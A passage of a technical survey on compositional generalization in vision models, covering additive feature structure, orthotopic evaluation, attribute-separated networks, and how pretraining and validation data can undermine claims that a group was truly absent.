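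Pretrained models do better than networks trained from scratch. Uselis and colleagues used fixed features from several pretrained models, including CLIP, trained to match images with captions, and DINO, trained on unlabelled images. When they estimated the vectors $u$ and $v$ from two combinations per value, the best model exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one attribute in every dataset. CLIP did best on colour and DINOv2 on shape. Training a small classifier on the features still required many combinations. With the largest DINO model on FSprites, accuracy on unseen combinations rose from 70% to 95% as the share of combinations in the classifier's training data rose from 25% to 93%. The pretraining data may also have included many of the "unseen" combinations.

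### Must the features add up?

Factored features and good generalization appeared together, but a network might generalize in some other way. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, start from the assumption that generalization succeeds and work out what the features must then look like. They set three conditions for a linear output layer on top of fixed features:

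- *Divisibility*: the output layer can assign some point in feature space to every combination.
- *Transferability*: after training on any permitted set of combinations, it classifies all the others correctly.
- *Stability*: training on a different permitted set gives the same probabilities for every image.

The proof covers $m$ attributes with two values each, and output layers trained by gradient descent on logistic loss. It shows that the features must be sums of one vector per attribute, and that changing one attribute must move the features in a direction at right angles to the direction for any other attribute. The features of all the combinations are then the corners of a rectangular box. The permitted training sets can be either all sets of $2^{m-1}+1$ combinations, which is just over half the total, or all sets made up of one combination and the $m$ others that differ from it in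 a single attribute.

The argument depends on the fact that this kind of training tends towards the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. For the boundary to stay the same whichever combinations are missing, every training point must be equally close to it. Only a box-like arrangement allows this for all attributes at once.

Stability is a strong condition, and Uselis and colleagues call it an idealization. The theorem would not apply to a network that classified every combination correctly but whose confidence varied from one training set to another. "Requires" in the paper's title therefore refers to a form of generalization much stricter than correct classification.

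In pretrained models, the structure is only partly present. Across CLIP, DINO and SigLIP, sums of attribute vectors explained 40% to 60% of the variation in the relevant part of the features, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. The average cosine similarity between directions for different attributes was about 0.1 (0 means perpendicular), compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Linear classifiers trained on 10% of the combinations and tested on another 10% scored higher when the model's features were more additive. But the models also differ in size and training data, either of which could have increased both additivity and classifier scores.

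### Degrees of novelty

With three or more attributes, a combination can be new in different ways. A small blue cube may be new because the training set had no example with all three values, or because it had no blue cubes of any size.

Earlier studies differed on this point, as Camposampiero and colleagues explain in their review. Montero and colleagues (2021) withheld a few selected pairs of attribute values and found that models that represented attributes more separately did not necessarily generalize better. Schott and colleagues (2022) tested supervised networks and concluded that many common architectural choices were not enough for generalization. Their test images could share all but one attribute value with a training image, which made the test easier. Madan and colleagues (2022) studied new pairings of object category and viewpoint, using a separate network to predict each.

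Camposampiero and colleagues put these tests on a single scale with a *compositional similarity index*, $c$. Their procedure, *orthotopic evaluation*, reserves some values of each attribute and withholds every image with more than $c$ reserved values. Suppose that "small", "blue" and "cube" are reserved:

| Image | Reserved values | $c=0$ | $c=1$ | $c=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large red ball | 0 | Train | Train | Train |
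| Large blue ball | 1 | Test | Train | Train |
| Large blue cube | 2 | Test | Test | Train |
| Small blue cube | 3 | Test | Test | Test |

At $c=0$, the reserved values never occur in training. At $c=1$, each one occurs, but no two occur together. At $c=2$, every pair occurs, and only the full combination is new. The procedure reserves more values at higher $c$ to keep about 60% of the images in training at every level, so differences between levels do not come from the size of the training set.

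A more obvious procedure is to withhold combinations of one pair of attributes at a time and train a new model for each pair. That takes 10 training runs for five attributes and 15 for six, whereas orthotopic evaluation always takes one. However, researchers cannot tell from a single low orthotopic score which pair of attributes caused it. Accuracy was also 11.6 points lower on average under orthotopic evaluation than in the pairwise tests, although the two methods ranked the main types of network similarly.

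The scores are stricter than those of Uselis and colleagues, which average over attributes. Here, a prediction counts only if every attribute is correct, so a network that is right 90% of the time on each of five attributes, with independent errors, would score 59%.

### What 5,000 models found difficult

Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 models this way, from small networks to recent convolutional networks and transformers. Almost all were perfect on familiar combinations, but accuracy on held-out combinations generally fell as $c$ decreased. In a version of MPI3D with some incorrect labels and two unlabelled attributes, for example, ResNet-50 scored 75.2% at $c=3$, 57.8% at $c=2$ and 38.1% at $c=1$.

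On dSprites (a set of flat shapes) and Shapes3D, most models were nearly perfect at $c=2$ and above but performed poorly at $c=1$. A network can succeed at $c=2$ without separating the attributes. If it treats "small cube" as a single unit, it can recognize a small blue cube because the training set includes small cubes in other colours. This doesn't work at $c=1$, where the training set has no small cubes.

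In the pairwise tests, shape and size was consistently among the hardest pairs of attributes. On dSprites, 14 of 18 ordinary networks scored 0.00% on unseen combinations of the two, and the best scored 17.8%. Random guessing would get about 6%, so most of these networks were systematically wrong. Pairs such as size and wall colour in Shapes3D were much easier.

One possible reason is that shape and size together determine an object's outline, whereas wall colour affects a different part of the image. Camposampiero and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, based on an idea from Montero and colleagues, but do not test it.

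Longer training did not solve the problem. The researchers trained a ResNet-101 on the Cars3D dataset of car images for 60,000 passes over the data instead of 250. It memorized the training images but did not generalize to new combinations.

Camposampiero and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet often lowered accuracy on unseen pairs. On Cars3D, a ResNet-101 trained from scratch averaged 59.7% on these pairs, compared with 26.3% for a pretrained one. Uselis and colleagues found that pretraining helped, but they kept the pretrained features fixed. Camposampiero and colleagues continued to train the whole network, which may have replaced useful general features with ones specific to the training combinations.

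### Separate paths for separate attributes

Using a separate network for each attribute, as Madan and colleagues did, remains the strongest approach in these experiments. On the dSprites test of shape and size, an updated version averaged 84.3% over five runs. The standard error was 15.7 points, so four runs were probably almost perfect and one scored only about 20%. But this approach adds three to six times as many parameters as a single network has in total.

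Camposampiero and colleagues introduce *Attribute Invariant Networks* (AINs), a compromise that adds only 6% to 16% to the number of parameters. Each attribute has its own first layer and its own output, but all attributes share the layers in between. During training, errors on colour do not alter the first layer for shape, and vice versa.

Accuracy on unseen combinations, in percent, was as follows on MPI3D, I-RAVEN, Cars3D and CLEVR, a set of computer-generated solids in different materials:

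| Dataset | ResNet-18 | AIN | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 41.6 | 54.0 | 70.8 |
| I-RAVEN | 11.3 | 66.2 | 76.1 |
| Cars3D | 33.9 | 43.9 | 46.7 |
| CLEVR | 24.7 | 54.3 | 54.0 |

AINs improved on ResNet-18 by an average of 23.4 points across all six datasets. I-RAVEN accounts for much of this gain, and the average over the other five is about 17 points.

Neither design prevents a network from using the wrong attribute. If blue cubes are missing from training, no blue training image shows a cube, so even a separate network for shape can learn to treat blue as evidence against "cube". Camposampiero and colleagues therefore claim only that their design encourages attributes to stay separate.

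Their results on dSprites and Shapes3D were similar to those of Schott and colleagues, but their results on MPI3D were much better. The cause of the improvement is unclear because the two studies used different networks and image processing, and Schott and colleagues predicted attributes as numbers instead of classes.

### When recombining components must work

If a model is built to combine components in the right way, one can sometimes prove that it will generalize. Wiedemer and colleagues do this for the reverse task, in which a model draws an image from a description of its components. Their images show two simple shapes, or sprites, that may overlap. A component function $\varphi_k$ draws sprite $k$ from its description $z_k$, and a composition function $C$ overlays the drawings:

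$$f(z) = C(\varphi_1(z_1), \dots, \varphi_K(z_K))$$

The training distribution $P$ has *compositional support* for the test distribution $Q$ if each component takes the same values in both:

$$\text{supp}\, P_{z_k} = \text{supp}\, Q_{z_k} \quad \text{for every } k$$

Compositional support does not ensure that the problem can be solved. If the same part of the rear sprite is hidden in every training image, a model can't learn what that part looks like, even though the sprite is familiar. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore also require *sufficient support*, which in this example means that for each version of one sprite, the other has to vary enough for every pixel of the first to be visible at least once.

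Suppose a model uses the correct $C$ and reproduces the training images exactly. Their theorem shows that it must also draw every new combination correctly, given both kinds of support, some smoothness conditions and one starting point where its component drawings are known to be right. In the simplest case, $C$ adds the two drawings. If sprite 1 moves while sprite 2 stays fixed, the change in the image comes entirely from $\varphi_1$ and would be the same with any other sprite 2. Adding up these changes recovers $\varphi_1$ up to a constant, which the starting point supplies.

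In one experiment, every training image showed one sprite with a standard appearance while the other varied, much like training on one row and one column of a grid. An ordinary network reached an $R^2$ of 0.948 on images like those in training but −0.500 over all combinations, worse than predicting the average image every time. A network with the correct $C$ built in reached 0.957 on the first test and 0.951 on the second. Both networks had the same training set, so the difference came from the architecture.

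The built-in network also did well, at 0.945, when the two sprites always had similar descriptions. This setup is closer to $k=2$ in the grid, where each shape has two colours, than to $k=1$, because each sprite can still vary somewhat while the other stays fixed.

The guarantee depends on knowing $C$. For sprites, $C$ is a rule for overlaying one picture on another. No comparable rule is known for how breed, pose and lighting combine in a photograph of a dog.

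### Does failure on BREEDS count?

A network that labels a polar bear as a fox in BREEDS has failed to generalize, but whether the failure is compositional depends on which attributes we use to describe the animal, as with the Dalmatian.

If subclass is the attribute, the source lacks compositional support, because "polar bear" is then an unseen value. On the scale of Camposampiero and colleagues, an unseen value corresponds to $c=0$, where every model failed. The comparison is unfair, though, because at $c=0$ the model has to name a value for which it has no training examples, whereas a BREEDS network has to output "bear", a label it was trained on. This difference helps explain why networks do much better than chance on BREEDS.

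The counterargument is that subclasses share parts, so a polar bear could be a held-out combination of a black bear's shape and an Arctic fox's white winter coat. For this combination to be in the discrete affine hull, the training images must also link the two coats, for example by showing the same kind of animal with dark fur in some images and white fur in others. Images of Arctic foxes might provide this link, since the foxes are brown in summer.

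However, the list of parts is probably incomplete. Polar bears have longer necks and narrower heads than black bears, and photographs of them are more likely to show ice. If the network fails because of the neck, the cause is an unseen value rather than an unseen combination.

The existing BREEDS results fit both views. Accuracy was higher when source and target subclasses were close relatives, but close relatives share more parts and are also more alike in general. Retraining the last layer recovered much of the lost accuracy. We would expect that if the features contained the right parts but the output layer combined them badly, but retraining would also help if the features happened to capture something new about polar bears.

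Annotating the parts would give better evidence. A researcher could record each subclass's coat, build and setting, then find the target subclasses whose values all occur in the source. A large drop in accuracy on these would point to a problem with combinations. If accuracy dropped mainly on subclasses with new values, the first view would be more plausible.

Recolouring the fur of black bears white in test photographs could give more decisive evidence, because the subclass would be familiar but its combination with white fur would be new. If a network fails on these images as often as on polar bears, the new combination is probably the cause. If it recognizes the recoloured bears but not the polar bears, it must be responding to some other difference. Recolouring could leave visible traces, so the test should include black bears recoloured in a familiar shade as a control.

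Without such evidence, failure on BREEDS leaves the question of composition open.

### One object at a time

The grids are also limited because each image usually contains a single object with a short list of attributes. With two objects, a model also has to work out which attribute belongs to which object. A red cube beside a blue ball has the same list of colours and shapes as a blue cube beside a red ball, so a model could detect every value correctly and still confuse the two scenes. Relations between objects raise a similar problem. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that their lists of values do not distinguish a cat on a person from a person on a cat.

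In photographs, how an attribute looks can also depend on the object. Red paint looks much the same on a cube and a ball, but a melted apple does not look like melted cheese. The difficulty with shape and size suggests that such interactions already matter in very simple images, and they are probably more common in photographs.

MPI3D narrows the gap only slightly. Its images come from a real camera, but they all show the same robot arm in the same laboratory. The noisy version of the dataset shows that the effect of $c$ does not depend on perfect labels or on labelling every attribute. But the two unlabelled attributes varied evenly across the images, whereas in bird photographs an unlabelled property such as the weather may well correlate with both the bird and the background.

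## Whether the group was really absent: pretraining, validation and tuning

Even when researchers delete a group from a training set, the model may already have trained on that group during pretraining, and researchers may later use examples of it to choose between models. A paper that claims a group was absent therefore has to specify which data excluded it.

### A network that already knows polar bears

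Researchers often take an image network *pretrained* on a large general collection and *fine-tune* it, which means continuing its training on the data for their own task. If the general collection is ImageNet, the network has already seen the subclasses that BREEDS is meant to withhold, because every BREEDS subclass is an ImageNet class. For example, it has trained on roughly 1,300 photographs of polar bears with the label "ice bear", even if the BREEDS split puts polar bears in the target. The test photographs are still new to the network, because BREEDS keeps ImageNet's division into training and test photographs.

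Yang and colleagues avoid the problem on Living-17 by training from scratch, but they start from a pretrained ResNet-50 for their other image datasets. Their attribute generalization results therefore combine one dataset without pretraining (Living-17) and two with it (NICO++ and ImageNetBG).

Pretraining teaches the network only part of the task. ImageNet treats polar bears and American black bears as separate classes, so nothing in pretraining puts both under one label, "bear". Fine-tuning on black bears and sloth bears has to produce a final layer that also works on whatever features the network developed for polar bears. This is reasonable to test, but it is easier than recognizing an animal the network never trained on.

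To measure how much easier Living-17 becomes when pretraining includes its 34 target subclasses, a researcher could pretrain one network on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and another on the remaining 966, then fine-tune both on the Living-17 source data. The difference in target accuracy would mostly be due to exposure to the target subclasses.

Exposure is harder to detect in other benchmarks. Mahajan and colleagues use pretrained networks in all their experiments, and deleting the 56 waterbirds on land from Waterbirds doesn't change the pretraining data. ImageNet includes several kinds of waterbird, and some of those photographs probably show a duck or a goose on grass, but we can't check this from the labels because they don't record backgrounds. Such photographs may have raised the absolute scores. They matter less for comparisons between CRM and its competitors, because all the methods start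 from pretrained weights.

### Better starting weights, better worst groups

Yang and colleagues also tested how much the pretraining data matter by changing the starting weights while keeping the task data the same. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for one architecture, the vision transformer ViT-B, fine-tuned by ERM without attribute labels. CheXpert is a set of chest X-rays, and SWAG consists of Instagram photographs with hashtags as labels.

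| Pretraining data | Images | Waterbirds | NICO++ | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 1.2 million | 49.4 | 33.3 | 40.4 |
| ImageNet-21K | 14 million | 69.9 | 50.0 | 47.5 |
| SWAG | 3.6 billion | 82.7 | 50.0 | 52.5 |
| OpenAI's CLIP data | 400 million | 26.5 | 33.3 | 42.2 |
| LAION-2B | 2.3 billion | 45.2 | 30.0 | 49.2 |

ImageNet-1K is the usual thousand-class version, and ImageNet-21K is a larger collection that contains it. Switching from ImageNet-1K to SWAG added 33 points on Waterbirds with the same training method and bird images. Yang and colleagues compared the effects of pretraining data, architecture and pretraining method, and concluded that the data had by far the biggest effect on worst-group accuracy.

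The last two rows, both for CLIP models, break the pattern. These models score lower on Waterbirds than the one pretrained on ImageNet-1K, despite having hundreds of times as many pretraining images, so more pretraining data is not enough by itself. The CLIP models were also trained by a different method from the first three, so the lower scores could be due to either the images or the training method.

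Of these three datasets, only NICO++ has groups that are missing from the fine-tuning data, and its scores are the least reliable. In a test group of six photographs, one photograph is the difference between 33.3% and 50.0%. ResNet-50 scored 40.0% on NICO++ after pretraining on either version of ImageNet, and Yang and colleagues had no SWAG weights for that model. The evidence that more pretraining data helps is therefore much weaker for absent groups than for rare ones.

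It is also unclear why larger collections help. SWAG presumably includes many more waterbirds on land than ImageNet-1K, but it may also produce better features for images in general. The X-ray scores favour the second explanation, since Instagram is unlikely to contain many chest X-rays and the ViT-B score rose by 12 points. But ResNet-50's score on CheXpert fell from 59.2% to 45.3% when ImageNet-21K replaced ImageNet-1K, so the X-ray evidence is weak too.

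A high score from a pretrained network is best read as a measure of transfer, or how well the network applies what it learned in pretraining to a task whose own data lack the group. This may be all that matters to a hospital that plans to use the same network. But the score is a poor guide to performance on groups missing from both the pretraining data and the task data, such as images from a scanner released after both were collected.

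### Looking for a gap in the web

With ImageNet, one can at least look up the classes. Absence is much harder to establish for models trained on captioned images from the web. Proving that a combination was absent means checking every image, and LAION-2B has more than two billion. OpenAI has not released the 400 million pairs behind its original CLIP models, so outsiders can't search them. Captions are also incomplete. A photograph of a dog beside a surfboard may have the caption "Best day of the summer", and a text search for the two objects would miss it.

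One way around this is to make new test images. Abbasi, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2024), in *Deciphering the Role of Representation Disentanglement*, point out that earlier studies of CLIP often failed to ensure that their test combinations were new to the model. They built ImageNet-AO, a dataset of single objects with unusual attributes, by pairing objects and attributes listed in existing datasets, generating pictures of the pairs with the image generator SDXL-turbo, filtering the pictures and excluding known combinations.

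The drawback is that the test images are synthetic, so a model may fail on one because of the unfamiliar pairing or because the picture looks artificial. Only pairings the generator can produce can be tested, which may favour the easier ones.

Uselis and colleagues used ImageNet-AO in their 2026 study of additive features. They ran captions such as "A picture of [noun]" through each model's text encoder to get a vector for the noun, and did the same for adjectives. Models whose image features were closer to a sum of a noun part and an adjective part were also more accurate. This extends their results on simple shapes to a much more varied vocabulary. However, the pairings may not have been new to every model they compared, because an exclusion list covers only the training data that somebody has searched.

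### Real photographs of new combinations

In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) instead used real test photographs and discarded those whose combination of objects occurs in the model's training data. They could search the training data because their models were trained on public collections, of 3 million to 400 million captioned images, and they repeated the search for each collection.

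The search covered 945 kinds of object. An object counted as present in a training example only if the caption named it and an automatic tagger found it in the image. A test example counted as new if each of its objects occurred somewhere in the training data but no training example contained all of them.

In the retrieval task, the models ranked a set of photographs for a given caption and succeeded if the right one was among the first ten. They also did the reverse, finding the caption for a photograph. The models did about as well on new combinations as on known ones when searching for photographs, but slightly worse on new ones when searching for captions.

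Wiedemer and colleagues could also predict success from how often each object occurred in training. They averaged the counts of the $n$ objects in an example with a geometric mean:

$$f_{\text{avg}} = \left(f(o_1) \cdot f(o_2) \cdots f(o_n)\right)^{1/n}$$

If one object occurs 100 times and another 10,000 times, the geometric mean is 1,000 and the ordinary average is 5,050, so a rare object pulls the geometric mean down sharply. Retrieval improved steadily as the geometric mean rose, for both new and known combinations, until the best models approached a perfect score. Wiedemer and colleagues infer that CLIP learns each object separately and can recombine them, and that the rarest object in a combination limits performance.

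This is the best available evidence that web-scale models handle held-out combinations in real photographs, but the definition of "new" is generous. A photograph of a dog, a surfboard and an umbrella counts as new if no training example has all three, even if thousands have dogs with surfboards and thousands have surfboards with umbrellas. By this definition, 17% to 44% of the captions were new combinations, as were 89% to 98% of the photographs, which usually show more objects than their captions mention. In controlled tests by Camposampiero and colleagues, combinations of three values whose pairs were all familiar were much easier than new pairs. Wiedemer and colleagues leave open how to treat familiar pairs.

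The search also misses objects that a caption doesn't name, so some of the "new" combinations probably do appear in the training images.

Retrieval is also an easy test, because if only a few of the photographs show a surfboard, a model can find the dog on the surfboard by searching for surfboards alone. Wiedemer and colleagues explain their formula with a search engine that finds images of one object and then filters them for the other. Such an engine would do well on this test without detecting which object is on top of the other. They expect their result to extend to combinations of object and background, but did not test this, and are less confident about scenes in which several objects each have their own attributes.

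### Removing a domain before pretraining

The most direct test is to delete the group from the pretraining data and retrain. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reviews work of this kind. It distinguishes an entirely unseen domain, such as sketches, from an unseen pairing of class and domain, such as sketches of dogs when the training data include sketches of other things. The first corresponds to an unseen value and the second to a held-out combination.

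The review cites a 2024 experiment by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, in which CLIP failed to generalize after they removed all non-natural images from its training data. It also cites Fang and colleagues (2022), who traced CLIP's robustness mainly to the distribution of its training data and less to dataset size, language supervision or the training objective. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle new kinds of image therefore probably came from having seen similar images in training.

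This result and the retrieval result are compatible. Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed a whole domain, making it an unseen value, whereas Wiedemer and colleagues tested new combinations of objects that each occurred in training. The two studies also used different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show how much harder an unseen value is than an unseen combination.

### "Out of distribution" for a model that never trained on the data

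Newer benchmarks sometimes report "in distribution" and "out of distribution" scores for commercial models. *AdaLoop* (Han, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this with VisRO, a collection of computer-generated visual puzzles. For most of the puzzles it describes, the out-of-distribution version has a harder scene or a different drawing style. But in Flow Free, where the model counts cells or turns along coloured pipes, the out-of-distribution version includes combinations of materials or rendering styles that the VisRO training set lacks.

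On Flow Free, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0% in distribution and 100.0% out of distribution. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 95.0% and 90.0%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.0% and 36.7%. Han and colleagues did not train these models on VisRO, and the models' actual training data is unknown, so they may have seen the combinations withheld from VisRO's training set. A different program also builds the paths in the out-of-distribution puzzles, which could explain why two of the models scored lower on them. The scores show how well current models solve these puzzles, but they provide little evidence of how models handle absent combinations.

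### Missing pairings in the validation set

A group can also return after training, through the validation set, if researchers choose the final model partly for its performance on that group.

NICO++ is the clearest example, because Yang and colleagues kept its 23 missing pairings in the validation set, while Mahajan and colleagues removed them. Based on Yang and colleagues' totals, these pairings have about 300 validation images in all, or about 13 each.

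Mahajan and colleagues also report results for the original version, and comparing the two versions shows that this leak had no consistent effect on worst-group accuracy. ERM and logit correction each scored 35.3% in both versions. Without the leak, supervised logit adjustment fell from 35.3% to 33.0%, but Group DRO rose from 33.7% to 36.7% and CRM from 39.0% to 40.3%.

The small size of the groups makes this less surprising. If 16 versions of a model all had a true accuracy of 50% on a pairing, with independent errors, the best of them would typically score about 75% on 13 images by luck. Choosing by such a score is close to choosing at random. The same leak could matter much more in a benchmark with larger validation groups.

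Deep feature reweighting (DFR) goes further and trains on the validation set. It first trains a network by ERM, then retrains the last layer on validation data with balanced groups. On NICO++, the last layer can therefore learn from photographs of pairings that are supposed to be absent. In the main comparison by Yang and colleagues, DFR has the highest worst-group accuracy on NICO++, at 38.0%, compared with 35.0% for ERM. Both figures vary by about 4 points between runs, so the extra images may not have helped. Either way, DFR's score should not count as a result on absent groups.

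### Choosing a model without the missing group

If the group is also removed from the validation set, the validation score no longer measures performance on it. For example, when waterbirds on land are missing from both training and validation, a classifier that recognizes waterbirds only on water can still be right on every validation image.

One way to choose settings without using the test group is to withhold a second group from training and pick the settings that work best on it. The researcher then uses those settings to train the final model on all the available groups. This is easy with NICO++, because hundreds of pairings remain and the researcher can withhold several in turn.

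The test on an absent group cannot be rehearsed on Waterbirds by withholding a second group, because only three groups remain once waterbirds on land are removed. Withholding landbirds on water leaves two groups in which bird and background always match, so the missing combinations can no longer be inferred. Withholding landbirds on land removes every land background, so the rehearsal would test an unseen attribute value instead of an unseen combination. Withholding waterbirds on water leaves no waterbirds. CelebA and MetaShift have the same problem because they also have two labels and two attribute values.

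In BREEDS, tuning on a second withheld group would mean removing some of the source subclasses from training. Entity-13 has ten per superclass, enough to withhold one or two, but Living-17 has only two, so withholding one would leave the network to learn "bear" from a single species. Even where a second group can be withheld, settings that work for it may not suit the group that is absent from the final test, since ERM's results on CelebA varied greatly with the dropped group. A researcher can avoid the issue by fixing all the settings in advance, but this may handicap a method that needs tuning.

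### What worst-class accuracy can replace

Yang and colleagues propose a simpler criterion for cases where nobody has labelled the attributes, which is to stop training when accuracy on the worst class is highest. They compared it with an oracle that picks the stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on the test set. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each criterion loses relative to that oracle:

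| Stop training at the highest | Living-17 | ImageNetBG | NICO++ | Average of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 1.6 | 0.7 | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 4.5 | 0.9 | 7.1 | 10.2 |

Worst-class accuracy is clearly the better selection criterion on average, but much of its advantage comes from datasets that have no missing groups. On CheXpert, for example, selecting by worst-class accuracy loses 0.4 points, while selecting by overall accuracy loses 30.9. On the three datasets with missing groups, the two criteria differ by less than 3 points.

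Living-17 is the fairest test of the three because its 4,420 validation images are a tenth of the source images and so contain no target subclasses. The loss of 1.6 points is measured against the best stopping point in the same training run, so it can be small even if the network handles the unseen subclasses badly throughout training. ERM's accuracy on the worst Living-17 class was 27.7%, and the best method in the main comparison reached 33.1%.

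Worst-class accuracy can therefore replace attribute labels on the validation images, because a model that fails on a large part of a class will usually have low accuracy on that class. But the validation set still has to include images of the missing group, because without them the classifier that recognizes waterbirds only on water would have perfect worst-class accuracy.

### When the test set does the choosing

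Some published results come from models that researchers selected by their test scores. Yang and colleagues do this openly in one of their three settings, where attribute labels are available throughout, to find the best performance each method could reach. Those scores are upper limits, as are the BREEDS figures for a retrained last layer, because Santurkar and colleagues chose the learning rate by test score.

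An analysis of the model can also use the held-out combinations. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) trained vision transformers, some of them pretrained, on shapes that each appeared in only two colours. The networks that kept shape and colour more separate also did better on the held-out pairings. To measure this separation, the paper trained a probe on generated images, some of which showed those pairings. The networks were not trained on these images, so the accuracy scores are unaffected. But the measure of separation relies on the held-out pairings and could not be computed in the same way if they were truly unavailable.

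### Checks before accepting a claim

A reader can settle most of these questions from the methods section and the appendices of a paper:

1. Find the starting weights. If the network trained from scratch, its training set is the whole record. If not, look for the group in the pretraining data. For BREEDS and ImageNet this takes a minute, and for a model with undisclosed data it can't be done.
2. If the paper reports a search of the pretraining data, check whether it covered the images or only the captions, and whether a "new" combination of three objects may contain familiar pairs.
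3. Count the group's examples in the validation set as well as the training set, and check whether any step of the method trains on validation data.
4. Find the rule for choosing settings and stopping points. "Oracle" or "best test accuracy" means that the score is an upper limit.
5. Look for a baseline with the same starting weights, the same data and the same amount of tuning. A gain over such a baseline can be real even if the group occurred in pretraining.
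6. Check how many test images the missing group has. If there are only six, one photograph moves the score by 17 points.
7. Compare the wording of the claim with what the researchers withheld. "Works on groups missing from the fine-tuning data" is often justified where "works on groups it has never seen" is not.
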